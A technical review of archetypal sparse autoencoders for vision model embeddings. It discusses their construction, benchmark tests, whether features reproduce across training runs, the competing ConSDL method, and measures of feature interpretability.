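A single archetype is the mean of the data. Cutler and Breiman proved that with two or more archetypes, at least one best solution has them all on the boundary of the data's convex hull, as long as there are fewer archetypes than data points on that boundary. Moving an archetype outwards, away from the others, enlarges the region that their weighted averages cover, so the error cannot rise.

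This makes archetypes extreme cases, whereas cluster centres are typical ones. For the ten numbers from 0 to 9, k-means with two clusters puts the centres at 2 and 7, with a total squared error of 20. Archetypal analysis with two archetypes picks 0 and 9, and the error is zero because every number in between is a weighted average of the two. The drawback is that a few outliers can pull archetypes towards them.

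### An early use on image features

In *Unsupervised Learning of Artistic Styles with Archetypal Style Analysis* (2018), Wynen, Schmid and Mairal applied archetypal analysis to deep image features well before archetypal SAEs existed. They described each painting by the means and covariances of its features in five layers of VGG-19, an image classifier that newer models have long replaced, and compressed these statistics to 4,096 numbers. They then fitted 256 archetypes to 95,997 artworks and, separately, 32 archetypes to 1,154 works by van Gogh.

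A painting's code lists the archetypal styles it contains, and an archetype's weights list the paintings that make it up. The paintings with the largest weights usually shared brushwork or colours, but those with smaller weights were often hard to interpret. One archetype consisted only of portraits, so the archetypes captured some content as well as style.

*Demographic Influences on Contemporary Art with Unsupervised Style Embeddings* (2020) later clustered artworks by three kinds of style embedding, one of them archetypal, and compared the clusters with WikiArt's style labels. The best agreement was 0.19, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. People could see what an archetype's main paintings had in common, but the embeddings did not reproduce the styles that art historians name.

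### From archetypes to an archetypal SAE

An archetypal SAE (A-SAE) keeps Cutler and Breiman's condition on the atoms, D = WA, where each row of W is non-negative and sums to one. It drops their requirement that the codes sum to one. The codes come from an ordinary SAE encoder and are non-negative and sparse.

Requiring the weights in each code to sum to one would limit the SAE. If each code had only one non-zero weight, that weight would have to be 1, and the SAE would do the same as k-means. Without the requirement, the weight can also express how strongly the feature is present. More generally, K atoms whose weights must sum to one cover only K − 1 dimensions, and a strong weight on "grass" would leave less for "rabbit".

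Reconstructions can therefore leave the convex hull of the data. Since ZD = (ZW)A and ZW has no negative entries, each reconstruction is a non-negative combination of embeddings. These combinations form a cone, which contains the hull and all stretched or shrunken versions of its points. *A Survey on Archetypal Analysis* (Alcacer, Epifanio and colleagues, 2025) lists the same pair of conditions for convex NMF, one of the two factorisation methods that reconstructed DINOv2 embeddings much less accurately than SAEs. An A-SAE is thus close to convex NMF with a trained encoder and a limit on the number of non-zero weights.

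W is impractically large because it needs one number for every pair of atom and embedding. With 3,840 atoms and 250 million patch embeddings, it would have about 960 billion entries. In principle, the points at the corners of the hull would be enough, since all the others are averages of them, but finding those corners in 768 dimensions is also impractical.

Fel and colleagues instead ran k-means on the embeddings and kept the 32,000 cluster centres, or centroids. These form a fixed matrix C, and the dictionary becomes D = WC, which shrinks W to about 123 million entries. Every centroid is an average of embeddings, so an average of centroids still lies in the hull of the data. On DINOv2, k-means worked better than the four other ways of choosing the points that they tested. Three of these used outlier detection, and the fourth took the corners of the hull after reducing the data to ten dimensions.

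Typical points work better than extreme ones, which is a little odd for a method named after archetypes. Alcacer and colleagues point out that A-SAE atoms do not inherit the meaning of archetypes as extremes, partly because the candidates are centroids and partly because nothing pushes the atoms outwards. Archetypal analysis reconstructs each point as a weighted average of archetypes, so the archetypes have to move to the boundary to reach extreme points. An A-SAE can reach those points by using larger weights instead of moving its atoms.

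The link to real images is also looser than in the study of paintings, because each centroid summarises about 7,800 patches on average and an atom may combine several centroids. A researcher can trace an atom to groups of similar patches, but not to a few particular pictures.

### The relaxed version

Centroids lie inside the hull of the data, so their own hull is smaller and some useful atoms may fall outside it. The relaxed archetypal SAE (RA-SAE) adds a small trainable offset to each atom:

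D = WC + Λ

Each row of Λ is the offset for one atom, and a constant δ limits the size of each offset. With δ = 0, the RA-SAE is an A-SAE.

Suppose embeddings have two coordinates and there are three centroids, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Their hull is a triangle. The atom (0.6, 0.8) lies in the triangle because it equals 0.2 × (1, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 1) + 0.4 × (1, 1). The atom (1, −0.3) lies outside it because none of the centroids has a negative coordinate. The closest point of the triangle is (1, 0), at a distance of 0.3. If the offset can move an atom at most δ = 0.1 away from the triangle, the closest it can get to (1, −0.3) is (1, −0.1). An offset of that length can turn the atom (1, 0) by at most about 6 degrees, but pointing it along (1, −0.3) would require a turn of about 17 degrees.

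Fel and colleagues define the limit differently in their formula, which bounds the squared norm of Λ by δ, and in their code, which bounds the length of each row by δ. The difference matters in this example because, if the formula applied to each row separately, δ = 0.1 would allow an offset of length 0.32, enough to reach (1, −0.3).

Some points outside the triangle need no offset. The vector (1.2, 0.5) lies outside, but multiplying (0.96, 0.4), which lies inside, by a weight of 1.25 produces it. Alcacer and colleagues describe an older relaxation of archetypal analysis that lets the averaging weights sum to anything between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. That would only stretch or shrink an atom, which an SAE can already do through its codes. The offset Λ is more useful because it can change an atom's direction.

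How much the offset changes an atom's direction depends on the atom's length. When each coordinate is scaled to a variance of one, an embedding with 768 coordinates typically has a length of about 28. An offset of length 1 turns an atom of that length by at most 2 degrees. But an atom that averages many dissimilar centroids can be much shorter, and if its length is 2, the same offset can turn it by up to 30 degrees.

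### What the published code does

Fel and colleagues published code for the dictionary, which replaces the decoder of a TopK or any other SAE. W starts as an identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and Λ starts at zero. Atom 1 is therefore centroid 1 at first, atom 2 is centroid 2, and so on. (There must be at least as many centroids as atoms, or some rows of W would start with nothing but zeros.) Each pass through the decoder then does the following:

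```
set negative entries of W to zero
divide each row of W by its sum
shorten any row of Λ that is longer than δ
D = W C + Λ
return Z D
```

Training adjusts W, Λ and the encoder, while C stays fixed. In the example with three centroids, the first row of W starts as (1, 0, 0). Suppose a gradient step changes it to (0.9, 0.3, −0.1). The next pass sets the negative entry to zero and divides the row by its sum, 1.2, which gives (0.75, 0.25, 0). This moves the atom from (1, 0) to (0.75, 0.25). The third centroid's weight can still become positive later, because the code applies the correction outside the gradient computation, so an entry set to zero keeps receiving gradients.

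Two runs with the same centroids start from the same dictionary, even if their random numbers differ. Critics have questioned the claim that archetypal SAEs find the same features every time, and this shared starting point is relevant to that claim.

### How much the constraint rules out

In the example, the cone covers only a quarter of the plane because all three centroids are on the same side of the origin. If we subtract their average, (⅔, ⅔), the centroids surround the origin, so the shifted triangle contains a vector in every direction. For example, it contains (⅓, −0.1), and multiplying that by a weight of 3 gives (1, −0.3), which is outside the original cone.

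The same should apply to the real experiments. Fel and colleagues standardised every coordinate before training, which normally includes subtracting the mean. The k-means centroids, weighted by cluster size, then average to zero. If the 32,000 centroids span all 768 dimensions, which is very likely, their cone is the entire space. One could then shrink any TopK dictionary until it fits inside the hull and enlarge the codes to compensate, without changing the reconstructions.

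So for centred data the constraint excludes no direction. It also does not guarantee that an atom resembles a real embedding. For example, the average of 100 perpendicular embeddings of equal length lies in their convex hull, but its cosine similarity with each of them is only 0.1.

In practice, RA-SAE atoms stayed close to the data. On DINOv2, the average cosine similarity between an atom and its most similar embedding was 0.94, against 0.45 for the TopK SAE and 0.91 for convex NMF. RA-SAE's R² was 89.3%, within 0.2 points of the TopK SAE's. If the data were centred, the atoms' closeness to the data comes from how training proceeds, probably largely because every atom starts at a centroid.

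### Alignment with classifier directions

A feature can be close to the data without mattering to the model, so Fel and colleagues designed a "plausibility" test that compares atoms with directions a classifier is known to use. The last layer of an image classifier has one vector per class, and the score for a class is the dot product of that vector with the embedding. The test finds the atom that aligns best with each class vector, then averages these alignments over all classes. An average of 1 means that every class vector has an exact counterpart in the dictionary.

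They ran the test on a Vision Transformer (ViT) trained as a classifier and on two convolutional networks, ConvNeXt and ResNet-50, with dictionaries of 512 to 32,000 atoms:

| Model | Atoms | TopK SAE | A-SAE | RA-SAE, δ = 0.1 | RA-SAE, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 512 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| ViT | 32,000 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| ConvNeXt | 512 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
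| ConvNeXt | 32,000 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50 | 512 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| ResNet-50 | 32,000 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

With 32,000 atoms, every archetypal variant scored higher than the TopK SAE on all three networks. The advantage was less consistent in small dictionaries. On ConvNeXt with 512 or about 1,000 atoms, the RA-SAEs with δ = 0.1 and δ = 1 scored lower than the TopK SAE.

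The test is useful because it applies an outside standard, since the class vectors come from the classifier and not from the SAE. But a score of 0.50 is far from a match, as it corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between a class vector and its best atom. The TopK SAE's score of 0.29 corresponds to 73 degrees. The best of 32,000 random directions in 768 dimensions would score about 0.15 by chance.

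Only the best atom for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes counts toward the score, so at least 31,000 of the 32,000 atoms don't affect it and could be meaningless. The ResNet results also show that a dictionary can score well without a separate atom for each class. The A-SAE reached 0.59 with 512 atoms, even though many classes had to share an atom, and using 60 times as many atoms added only 0.02.

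The published comparison also lacks a useful control, a score for the untrained centroids that the A-SAE starts from. The embeddings of one class tend to cluster in the direction of that class's vector, so the centroids might align with the class vectors before any SAE training. Without that score, we can't tell how much of the A-SAE's lead over the TopK SAE comes from training. The further rise from 0.37 to 0.50 on the ViT does show that the offset helped there.

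### Recovering objects from collages

In their "soft identifiability" test, Fel and colleagues knew in advance which concepts the images contained. They used an image generator to make twelve sets of objects, such as gems, flowers or playing cards, with 9 to 20 objects in each. From each set they made 4,000 collages of four objects, half for training and half for testing. A vision model computed one pooled embedding per collage, and each method learned a dictionary from these embeddings with as many atoms as there were objects in the set.

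For each object, they searched for the atom and threshold that best predict whether the object is in a collage. They predicted that the object was present if the atom's weight was above the threshold. The score is the share of correct predictions, averaged over objects and sets. On DINOv2, the A-SAE scored 0.95 and the RA-SAE 0.94, while the TopK SAE scored 0.81. Results for ResNet-50, SigLIP and the ViT were similar, with the A-SAE slightly ahead of the RA-SAE each time. *Archetypal SAEs* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), a summary of the work for a wider audience, reports that ordinary SAEs often fuse different objects into one feature.

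The gap is larger than it looks, because even a useless atom gets a high score. If a set has 20 objects and each is equally likely to appear, any given object is missing from 80% of the collages. Setting the threshold so high that the prediction is always "absent" therefore gives 80% accuracy, or 56% with nine objects. For the flowers, convex NMF scored 0.63, the TopK SAE 0.77 and the A-SAE 0.96.

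Convex NMF had the lowest average of the twelve methods on all four models (0.76 on DINOv2), even though it builds its atoms from averages of data points, as the A-SAE does. The hull constraint therefore can't explain the A-SAE's success by itself. The encoder, the starting point or the training procedure must also contribute, but the test doesn't separate their effects.

Using one atom per object makes the task much easier than decomposing ordinary photographs, and it leaves no spare atoms for a method to split an object's features across. Nobody knows how many concepts a collection of photographs contains, and SAEs for real images have thousands of atoms. The collages were also designed without nested categories, so they don't test for absorption.

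The score also measures the codes more than the atoms. A high score means that some atom's weight rises and falls with the presence of a gem, but the test never compares the atom with the embedding of that gem alone. Two objects may even share their best atom, since the search runs separately for each object. The result is good evidence that an A-SAE can separate a small, known number of distinct objects, but it doesn't show how well the method works with thousands of atoms and overlapping concepts.

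## Does training again give the same features?

An SAE starts training with random weights and processes the embeddings in random order. If a second run gives different features, a feature from the first may reflect that randomness rather than the vision model. In SAEs trained on DINOv2 embeddings, Fel and colleagues looked for the features that matter most for pictures of rabbits. The second most important feature in one run had no counterpart in another, where the closest atom had a cosine similarity of only 0.58 to it.

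### The stability score

Atoms come in no particular order, so atom 12 of one dictionary may correspond to atom 1,700 of another. The usual score therefore pairs them up before comparing them. For two dictionaries D and D′, each with k atoms of length one, it is

stability = max over π of (1/k) Σᵢ Dᵢ · D′π(i)

where a pairing π gives each atom of D its own partner in D′. For atoms of length one the dot product is the cosine similarity, so stability is the average cosine similarity under the best pairing. A score of 1 means that both dictionaries contain the same atoms. Even four atoms allow 24 pairings, and 2,000 atoms allow far too many to try, but a method called the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one directly. Some researchers report one minus the score, as a distance.

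An average hides how the matches are distributed. Suppose the atoms from run A point along the first four coordinate axes. Run B finds the first two again but replaces the others with directions perpendicular to all of A's atoms. The cosines are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so stability is 0.5. Run C finds these four atoms, with zeros in any further coordinates:

(½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½), (½, −½, −½, ½)

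Each feature in run C has a cosine of 0.5 with its partner in run A, so stability is again 0.5, even though run C reproduced none of A's features exactly and run B reproduced half of them.

Fel and colleagues interpret a stability score of about 0.5 to mean that roughly half the concepts are kept and half are replaced. Figures for individual atoms suggest a less even split. Choi and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs with 12,288 atoms on CLIP embeddings, and their stability was 0.53. Only about 4,000 atoms, a third of the dictionary, had an average similarity above 0.7 with their partners in two other runs. If half the atoms had recurred exactly, half would have passed that threshold. For comparison, two dictionaries of 2,000 random directions in 768 dimensions would have a stability of roughly 0.1.

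### Results for archetypal dictionaries

Fel and colleagues measured stability for the dictionaries of 2,000 atoms on DINOv2 described earlier, using runs that differed only in the random seed:

| Method | R² | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 83.9% | 0.710 |
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.542 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 89.9% | 0.539 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.925 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 |
| RA-SAE | 89.3% | 0.927 |

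The RA-SAE, whose atoms are weighted averages of cluster centres plus a small offset, was the only method in the table that was both as stable as the NMF methods and about as accurate as the TopK SAE. The most similar pair of atoms from two TopK runs had a cosine similarity of 0.993, so at least one TopK feature was almost the same in both.

Fel and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for this stability. If two versions of the data, A and A′, differ by at most ε, then any archetypal dictionaries D and D′ built from them satisfy

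‖D − D′‖ ≤ √k ε + 2√k min(‖A‖, ‖A′‖)

For identical data, ε is zero and the limit is 2√k‖A‖, where ‖A‖ is the length of the dataset written as one vector. No atom in the convex hull is longer than the longest embedding, so any two archetypal dictionaries stay within this limit, even if they have no atom in common. The bound therefore doesn't show that retraining gives similar atoms, and the evidence for stability comes from the experiments.

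### The shared starting dictionary

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, argue that the experiments don't show that archetypal SAEs learn the same features each time they are trained. Archetypal runs with the same cluster centres start from the same dictionary, and differ only in the encoder's starting weights and the order of the batches. Ordinary SAEs start from different random dictionaries. Two archetypal runs would therefore have a stability of 1 before any training, and would keep it if training did nothing.

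Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, where two runs agree at the end of training, from stabilisation, where runs from different starting points move towards the same solution. Only stabilisation is evidence that the data determine the dictionary.

To see how much the shared start contributes, they gave a TopK SAE the same cluster centres as its first dictionary and then trained it without any archetypal constraint. They used Fel and colleagues' public example, which trains on DINOv2 patch embeddings of rabbit pictures, and repeated the test on Pythia-160M, a small language model. The distances are one minus stability, so lower is better:

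| Method and starting dictionary | DINOv2 distance | DINOv2 R² | Pythia distance | Pythia R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE, random | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal SAE, cluster centres | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| TopK SAE, cluster centres | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

On DINOv2, the shared start alone raised the TopK SAE's stability to 0.93, and adding the archetypal constraint lowered it to 0.76. The archetypal SAE was still more stable than a TopK SAE with a random start, the comparison Fel and colleagues made, but in this test the gain came from the shared start rather than the constraint.

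However, the test covers only one image class, and its R² of under 0.6 is far below the 0.89 that Fel and colleagues reached on all of ImageNet. An SAE that fits its data poorly may have changed little from its initial weights, which would also make it look stable. Brzozowski and Chung used the settings from the example without trying others, and acknowledge that longer training could change how the methods rank.

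The only direct test of stabilisation was on the language model. It used pairs of SAEs with 4,096 atoms, trained on 50 million tokens of text, and tracked the average distance from each atom to its nearest neighbour in the other run. For TopK SAEs with random starts, the distance fell to about 0.17. For archetypal SAEs with random averaging weights, it fell from about 0.88 to 0.35. So the archetypal runs converged, but more slowly than the unconstrained TopK runs.

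This random start may put the archetypal SAE at a disadvantage. Brzozowski and Chung had subtracted the mean from the data, so the cluster centres surrounded the origin. If the random weights were spread over thousands of centres, most of their contributions would cancel, and the atoms would start as short vectors that resemble no cluster. A fairer test would rerun k-means with a different random seed for each SAE, so that every dictionary starts close to the data but from different centres. If the trained dictionaries still matched, a shared start could not explain the match.

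With a fixed start, anyone who has the same cluster centres can obtain nearly the same features, which is useful in practice. Sharing the trained dictionary would work just as well, and neither approach would show that the features are properties of DINOv2 itself.

### Crowded atoms and cosine similarity

Brzozowski and Chung also object to using cosine similarity on data that is not centred. Cosine similarity measures angles from the origin, so if all embeddings lie far from the origin in roughly the same direction, the angles between them are small however else they differ. In the earlier example with cluster centres (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the cosine between (1, 0) and (1, 1) is 0.71, but after subtracting the average of all three centres it is −0.32.

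In the rabbit data, the average cosine between two cluster centres was 0.298 before centring and about zero afterwards. Fel and colleagues' paper describes standardising every coordinate, which would remove the problem, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public example or the accompanying software library. This casts doubt on scores from the example but doesn't prove that the paper's own figures came from uncentred data. Brzozowski and Chung centred the data for the result with the shared start, so the missing step doesn't affect it.

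Two other figures that Fel and colleagues report help to judge how much a common direction could matter. Coherence is the highest absolute cosine between two atoms of the same dictionary. It was 0.97 for the RA-SAE and 0.73 for the TopK SAE, so the RA-SAE contained at least one pair of near-duplicates. Stable rank was 5.9 for the RA-SAE and 141.6 for the TopK SAE. For atoms of length one, it equals

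stable rank = k / (max over u of Σᵢ (Dᵢ · u)²)

where u is any direction of length one. One divided by the stable rank is therefore the average squared cosine between the atoms and the direction they share most. This is 0.17 for the RA-SAE, which corresponds to a typical cosine of 0.41. For the TopK SAE the typical cosine is 0.08.

Fel and colleagues treat a low stable rank as a sign of useful structure. It could also come from the kind of offset that Brzozowski and Chung describe, or from atoms that lie on both sides of the origin along one strong axis. The second arrangement would not inflate the cosines in the same way. Either way, if the atoms had length one when Fel and colleagues computed the stable rank, the average cosine between two RA-SAE atoms is at most 0.17. This is lower than the average in the uncentred rabbit data, but that may be only because ImageNet is more varied than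 pictures of rabbits.

An offset of this size can't produce a stability of 0.93 if atoms are paired at random. But the Hungarian algorithm chooses the best pairs, and good matches are easier to find when atoms are crowded together. The two NMF methods, which were also very stable, had stable ranks of 5.4 and 6.7 and a coherence of 0.999. Choi and colleagues measured the effect of crowding for their own dictionary method on CLIP. Its stability fell from 0.85 to 0.78 when they removed near-duplicates, which made up 41% of the atoms.

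To check for crowding in the RA-SAE, one could compare each atom with its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary. If that similarity is typically close to 0.93, finding an equally similar atom in another run is weak evidence that both runs learned the same feature. Coherence doesn't show this because it measures only the closest pair in the dictionary.

### What may survive when atoms change

Two runs with a low stability score can still span the same subspace. In the example with four atoms, run C has none of run A's atoms, but its atoms span the same four-dimensional space. According to Li's summary in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), Gerasimov and colleagues found in 2026 that subspaces reproduced across seeds where single features did not.

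This could plausibly happen with a concept that varies continuously, such as an object's angle. If its embeddings fill a plane evenly, no pair of directions in the plane is better than another, and each run may find a different pair. A researcher could then trust the plane but not the individual features. For other concepts, sparsity should favour one solution. An image that contains only A's second atom needs one weight in A's dictionary but four in C's. Two of those four are negative, and an SAE with non-negative codes can't produce them.

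Choi and colleagues grouped the atoms of CLIP dictionaries into clusters and compared the cluster centres across runs. Differences between the training methods grew as the clusters became smaller. Two dictionaries can therefore agree on broad groups of features but differ on the features within each group.

How often a feature is active also seems to affect whether it reappears in another training run. Li reports that Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five SAEs on SigLIP embeddings in 2025 and found that the most active features were stable. This fits how SAEs learn. Training updates an atom only when it is active, so a rare atom may receive too few updates to settle on the same direction in every run.

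Tests by Choi and colleagues on synthetic data, for which they knew the true atoms, support this explanation. When all 3,072 atoms were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered them with an average cosine of 0.98. The average was 0.76 when frequency was inversely proportional to rank, so that the hundredth most common atom appeared about a hundredth as often as the most common one. With 12,288 atoms, the SAE scored higher when frequencies were unequal (0.36) than when they were equal (0.18), probably because it learned the common atoms and missed the rest, whereas with equal frequencies it learned almost none.

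The stability score counts every atom equally, so many unstable rare features can lower it even when the features that account for most of the weights are reproducible. This instability may be acceptable for a general description of a model, but it is a more serious problem for someone looking for rare features, for example to find an unusual cause of errors.

### Do matched features have the same effect?

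Two atoms can point in the same direction and still differ as features, because a feature includes its weights across images. If one atom is active on rabbits' ears and its partner on their paws, removing them changes different patches. Li tested this by editing the vision model. The test takes a feature at one layer and subtracts its contribution, the atom times its weight, from every embedding. The remaining layers then run as usual, and Li records how the output changes. Li does the same with the feature's partner from another run and computes

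error = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

where δ is the change from removing the original feature, δ′ is the change from removing its partner, and the sums run over 500 test images. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, which means that the two changes differ by at most half the size of the original one.

Li trained five ReLU SAEs for each setting, sampled 128 features from each, and compared them with their partners in the other four, which gives 2,560 pairs:

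| Model and layer (of 12) | Atoms | Pairs that pass | Features that pass in all four other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 50 of 640 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 211 of 640 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 368 of 640 |

When Li shuffled the partners among the sampled features, none of 4,608 pairs passed, so the matches are far better than chance. But the share of reproducible features varies too much between settings for a single answer about vision models. Dictionary size is probably one cause. Li developed the test on layer 11 of DINOv2 with 6,144 atoms, where 41% of pairs passed. Halving the number of atoms raised this to 70%.

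Similar directions were not enough for a pair to pass. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 512 pairs had cosines above 0.7 both between their atoms and between the encoder directions that activate them, and 208 of these pairs failed. A formula that Li gives for the error at the edited layer itself helps to explain this:

layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the two atoms, ρ is the cosine between their weights across all patches, and r is the size of the partner's weights relative to the original's. The lowest layer error any r can give is 1 − (cρ)², so the error can be 0.25 or less only if cρ is at least 0.87. Two atoms with a cosine of 0.7 can't meet this condition, even if they are active on the same patches with the same relative strength.

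Li predicted the result of the full test using a cut-off of 0.25 for the layer error, with 23 to 34 mistakes per 2,560 pairs. A rule based on the cosines of atoms and encoder directions gave 57 to 86 mistakes. Comparing contributions at one layer is a fairly reliable check that takes little computation, but features can still affect later layers differently. For example, one pair had a layer error of 0.18 on a fresh set of images but an output error of 0.45.

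Li also tested whether a feature without a close partner had been split among several features in the other run. For each feature, Li used regression to find the closest weighted sum of all the other SAE's contributions. Among the weakly matched pairs, which numbered 544 to 2,048 depending on the setting, at most 11 of these sums passed in any setting. So simple splitting explains few of the failures. The two SAEs could still share subspaces, because the regression could only rescale contributions as the second SAE had computed them. Two SAEs can span the same space even if no fixed weighting converts one's codes into the other's.

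Li trained the SAEs on only 4,000 photographs, which may have lowered the pass rates. None of the SAEs was archetypal, so this experiment doesn't show whether matched RA-SAE features have the same effect.

### Training without an encoder

Choi and colleagues suspect that the encoder's inaccurate codes contribute to instability, because each update of the dictionary depends on them. Their method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), is the encoder-free approach that recovered nearly all atoms in their synthetic tests. Each training step has three parts:

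1. With the dictionary fixed, search for the best code for each embedding under an L1 penalty.
2. Keep the same atoms active, but recompute their weights without the penalty, which undoes the shrinkage.
3. With the codes fixed, update the dictionary to reduce the reconstruction error. A penalty pushes apart atoms that are active on the same embedding and point in similar directions.

They tested ConSDL on ImageNet embeddings with three dictionary sizes, three levels of sparsity and three random seeds. Besides stability, they measured how strongly the weights of matched atoms correlate across embeddings. The table gives averages over the nine combinations of size and sparsity:

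| Method | CLIP stability | CLIP weight correlation | DINOv2 stability | DINOv2 weight correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| ConSDL | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

ConSDL's advantage in stability depends on the method it is compared with. MP-SAE, which picks atoms one after another, had an average stability of 0.82 across two vision and two language models, close to ConSDL's 0.84. But MP-SAE's weight correlation was 0.49, against 0.78 for ConSDL, and about a quarter of its atoms were dead or duplicates, compared with almost none for ConSDL.

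Choi and colleagues describe R² as similar to that of the SAEs, though not consistently above the best of them, so the gains did not come from a poor fit. In a test on CLIP with 12,288 atoms and about 116 non-zero weights, recomputing the weights raised R² from 0.87 to 0.92. That version had no penalty on similar atoms, and 5,564 of its atoms were duplicates. Adding the penalty left one duplicate but lowered the stability score from 0.85 to 0.78. The dictionary trained with the penalty is still the better one, because duplicates had inflated the higher score.

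For the largest CLIP dictionaries, ConSDL took about ten times as long as a TopK SAE to train on each embedding, and 23 times as long to compute a code afterwards. Choi and colleagues also tried to include archetypal SAEs in the comparison but could not get results steady enough to report.

ConSDL's seeds change both the starting dictionary and the order of the data, so the shared-start objection doesn't apply to its scores. In the synthetic tests, methods whose runs agreed more closely also recovered the true atoms better, with a correlation of 0.90. This supports using stability as a check when the true atoms are unknown. However, stability can't rule out an error that every run makes. For example, if the training objective favours absorption, every run may learn the same "animal" feature that is inactive on dogs.

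The features also depend on the dictionary size. In the smallest CLIP dictionary, ConSDL learned one atom for golden retrievers. In the largest, six atoms were similar to it, including ones for fur, tails, muzzles and puppies. Across the four models, 45% to 55% of the reproducible atoms in the smallest dictionary had at least two similar atoms in the largest. Retraining ConSDL with the same settings should recover most features, but a larger dictionary will give a different and more detailed list.

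## Do the features match concepts that people recognise?

A feature can reappear in every training run and still mean nothing to a person. Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the ten or twenty images on which its weight is highest. They might call it "parrot" if all of them show parrots. This is quick, but these few extreme cases can suggest a clear meaning that the feature doesn't have.

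### What the top images leave out

Most of the images on which a feature is active never appear in such a display. In a TopK SAE with 1,024 atoms and K = 32, the average feature is active on one image in 32, or about 1,560 out of 50,000, so the top sixteen are about 1% of the images that activate it. The rest may also show parrots or other green things, or they may have nothing in common. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) describes how to build a network in which a unit's top natural images differ from what it usually responds to. This proves that top images can mislead, but not that they often do, because the network is deliberately built to produce the mismatch.

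Researchers also choose which features to show. A dictionary with thousands of atoms will probably contain some with striking top images even if most are unclear, so the chosen examples are weak evidence about the rest.

Whole images can also obscure the detail a feature responds to. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found that features in early layers often activate on only a few patches, sometimes just one, so it displays the patches with the highest weights instead of the full image.

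Even the right patches may fit several interpretations. *From Activation to Intervention* describes two features that are active in nearly the same places, although one represents the presence of a pattern and the other its density. For whole ImageNet photographs, such overlap seems to be rare. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) took the sixteen top images for each of about 12,000 features in a CLIP SAE and compared every pair of features. Only 20 of the 75 million pairs shared eleven or more images. But a feature that shares none of its top images with other features can still be ambiguous, because those images may have several things in common.

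*From Activation to Intervention* measured how much the top images reveal. GPT-5.6-Terra, a language model that can process images, received evidence about a feature and two new images, and had to pick the one on which the feature had the higher weight. Guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for DINOv3 features, with 1,000 features for each collection:

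| Evidence | NABirds | CUB (birds) | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description written from top images | 62.8 | 59.0 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| Top images | 66.3 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| Top images and low-weight images | 73.0 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| The same, plus edited images | 74.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

Adding images with low weights raised accuracy by six to seven points on the bird and car collections. This takes little extra computation, since the SAE has already computed those weights. The edited images are made by raising or lowering one feature's weight in the patch embeddings and decoding the result into a picture. In one case, it was unclear from the top and low-weight images whether a feature represented pale tail feathers, the pose of the tail or flight. In the edited images, the tail turned white.

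Edits helped less, and they slightly lowered accuracy on ImageNet. They are also imprecise, since editing a patch feature moved it in the intended direction only 64% of the time. The test was deliberately hard, because the two images in each pair had similar embeddings but very different weights for the feature. But it left out features that were often active on backgrounds, and those may be the hardest to interpret.

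### The monosemanticity score

Looking at images one feature at a time doesn't scale to thousands of features, so Pach and colleagues proposed a number that a computer can calculate. A feature is monosemantic if it responds to a single concept. Their monosemanticity score is the average similarity between pairs of images, weighted by how strongly both images activate the feature:

MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

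Both sums run over all pairs of different images n and m. The term aₙ is the feature's weight on image n, rescaled so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. The term sₙₘ is the cosine similarity between the two images' embeddings from a separate vision model (DINOv2 in the main results).

Suppose only three images have non-zero weights. Two show parrots and have a similarity of 0.8 to each other. The third shows a ruler and has a similarity of 0.1 to each parrot image. If the weights are 1 and 0.8 for the parrots and 0.1 for the ruler, the score is (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.008) / (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.08) = 0.67. If the ruler's weight rises to 1, the score falls to 0.32.

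(The formula in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the sum of their weights. That can't be how the published scores were calculated, since some reach 1.00. Under the printed formula, a feature that is fully active on 1% of the images would score only about 0.0001 even if those images were identical.)

On ImageNet, the raw coordinates of CLIP's embeddings all scored about 0.01. SAE features at CLIP's output layer averaged 0.12 to 0.23, depending on the variant and the number of atoms, and the best feature in each SAE scored between 0.57 and 1.00. In layer 11, the averages were only 0.03 to 0.06. Even when an SAE had no more atoms than the embedding has coordinates, about 90% of its features scored higher than the raw coordinates. Sparser codes gave higher scores but worse reconstructions. Reducing K from 50 to 1 raised the average score from 0.07 to 0.37 but lowered R² from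 75% to 31%.

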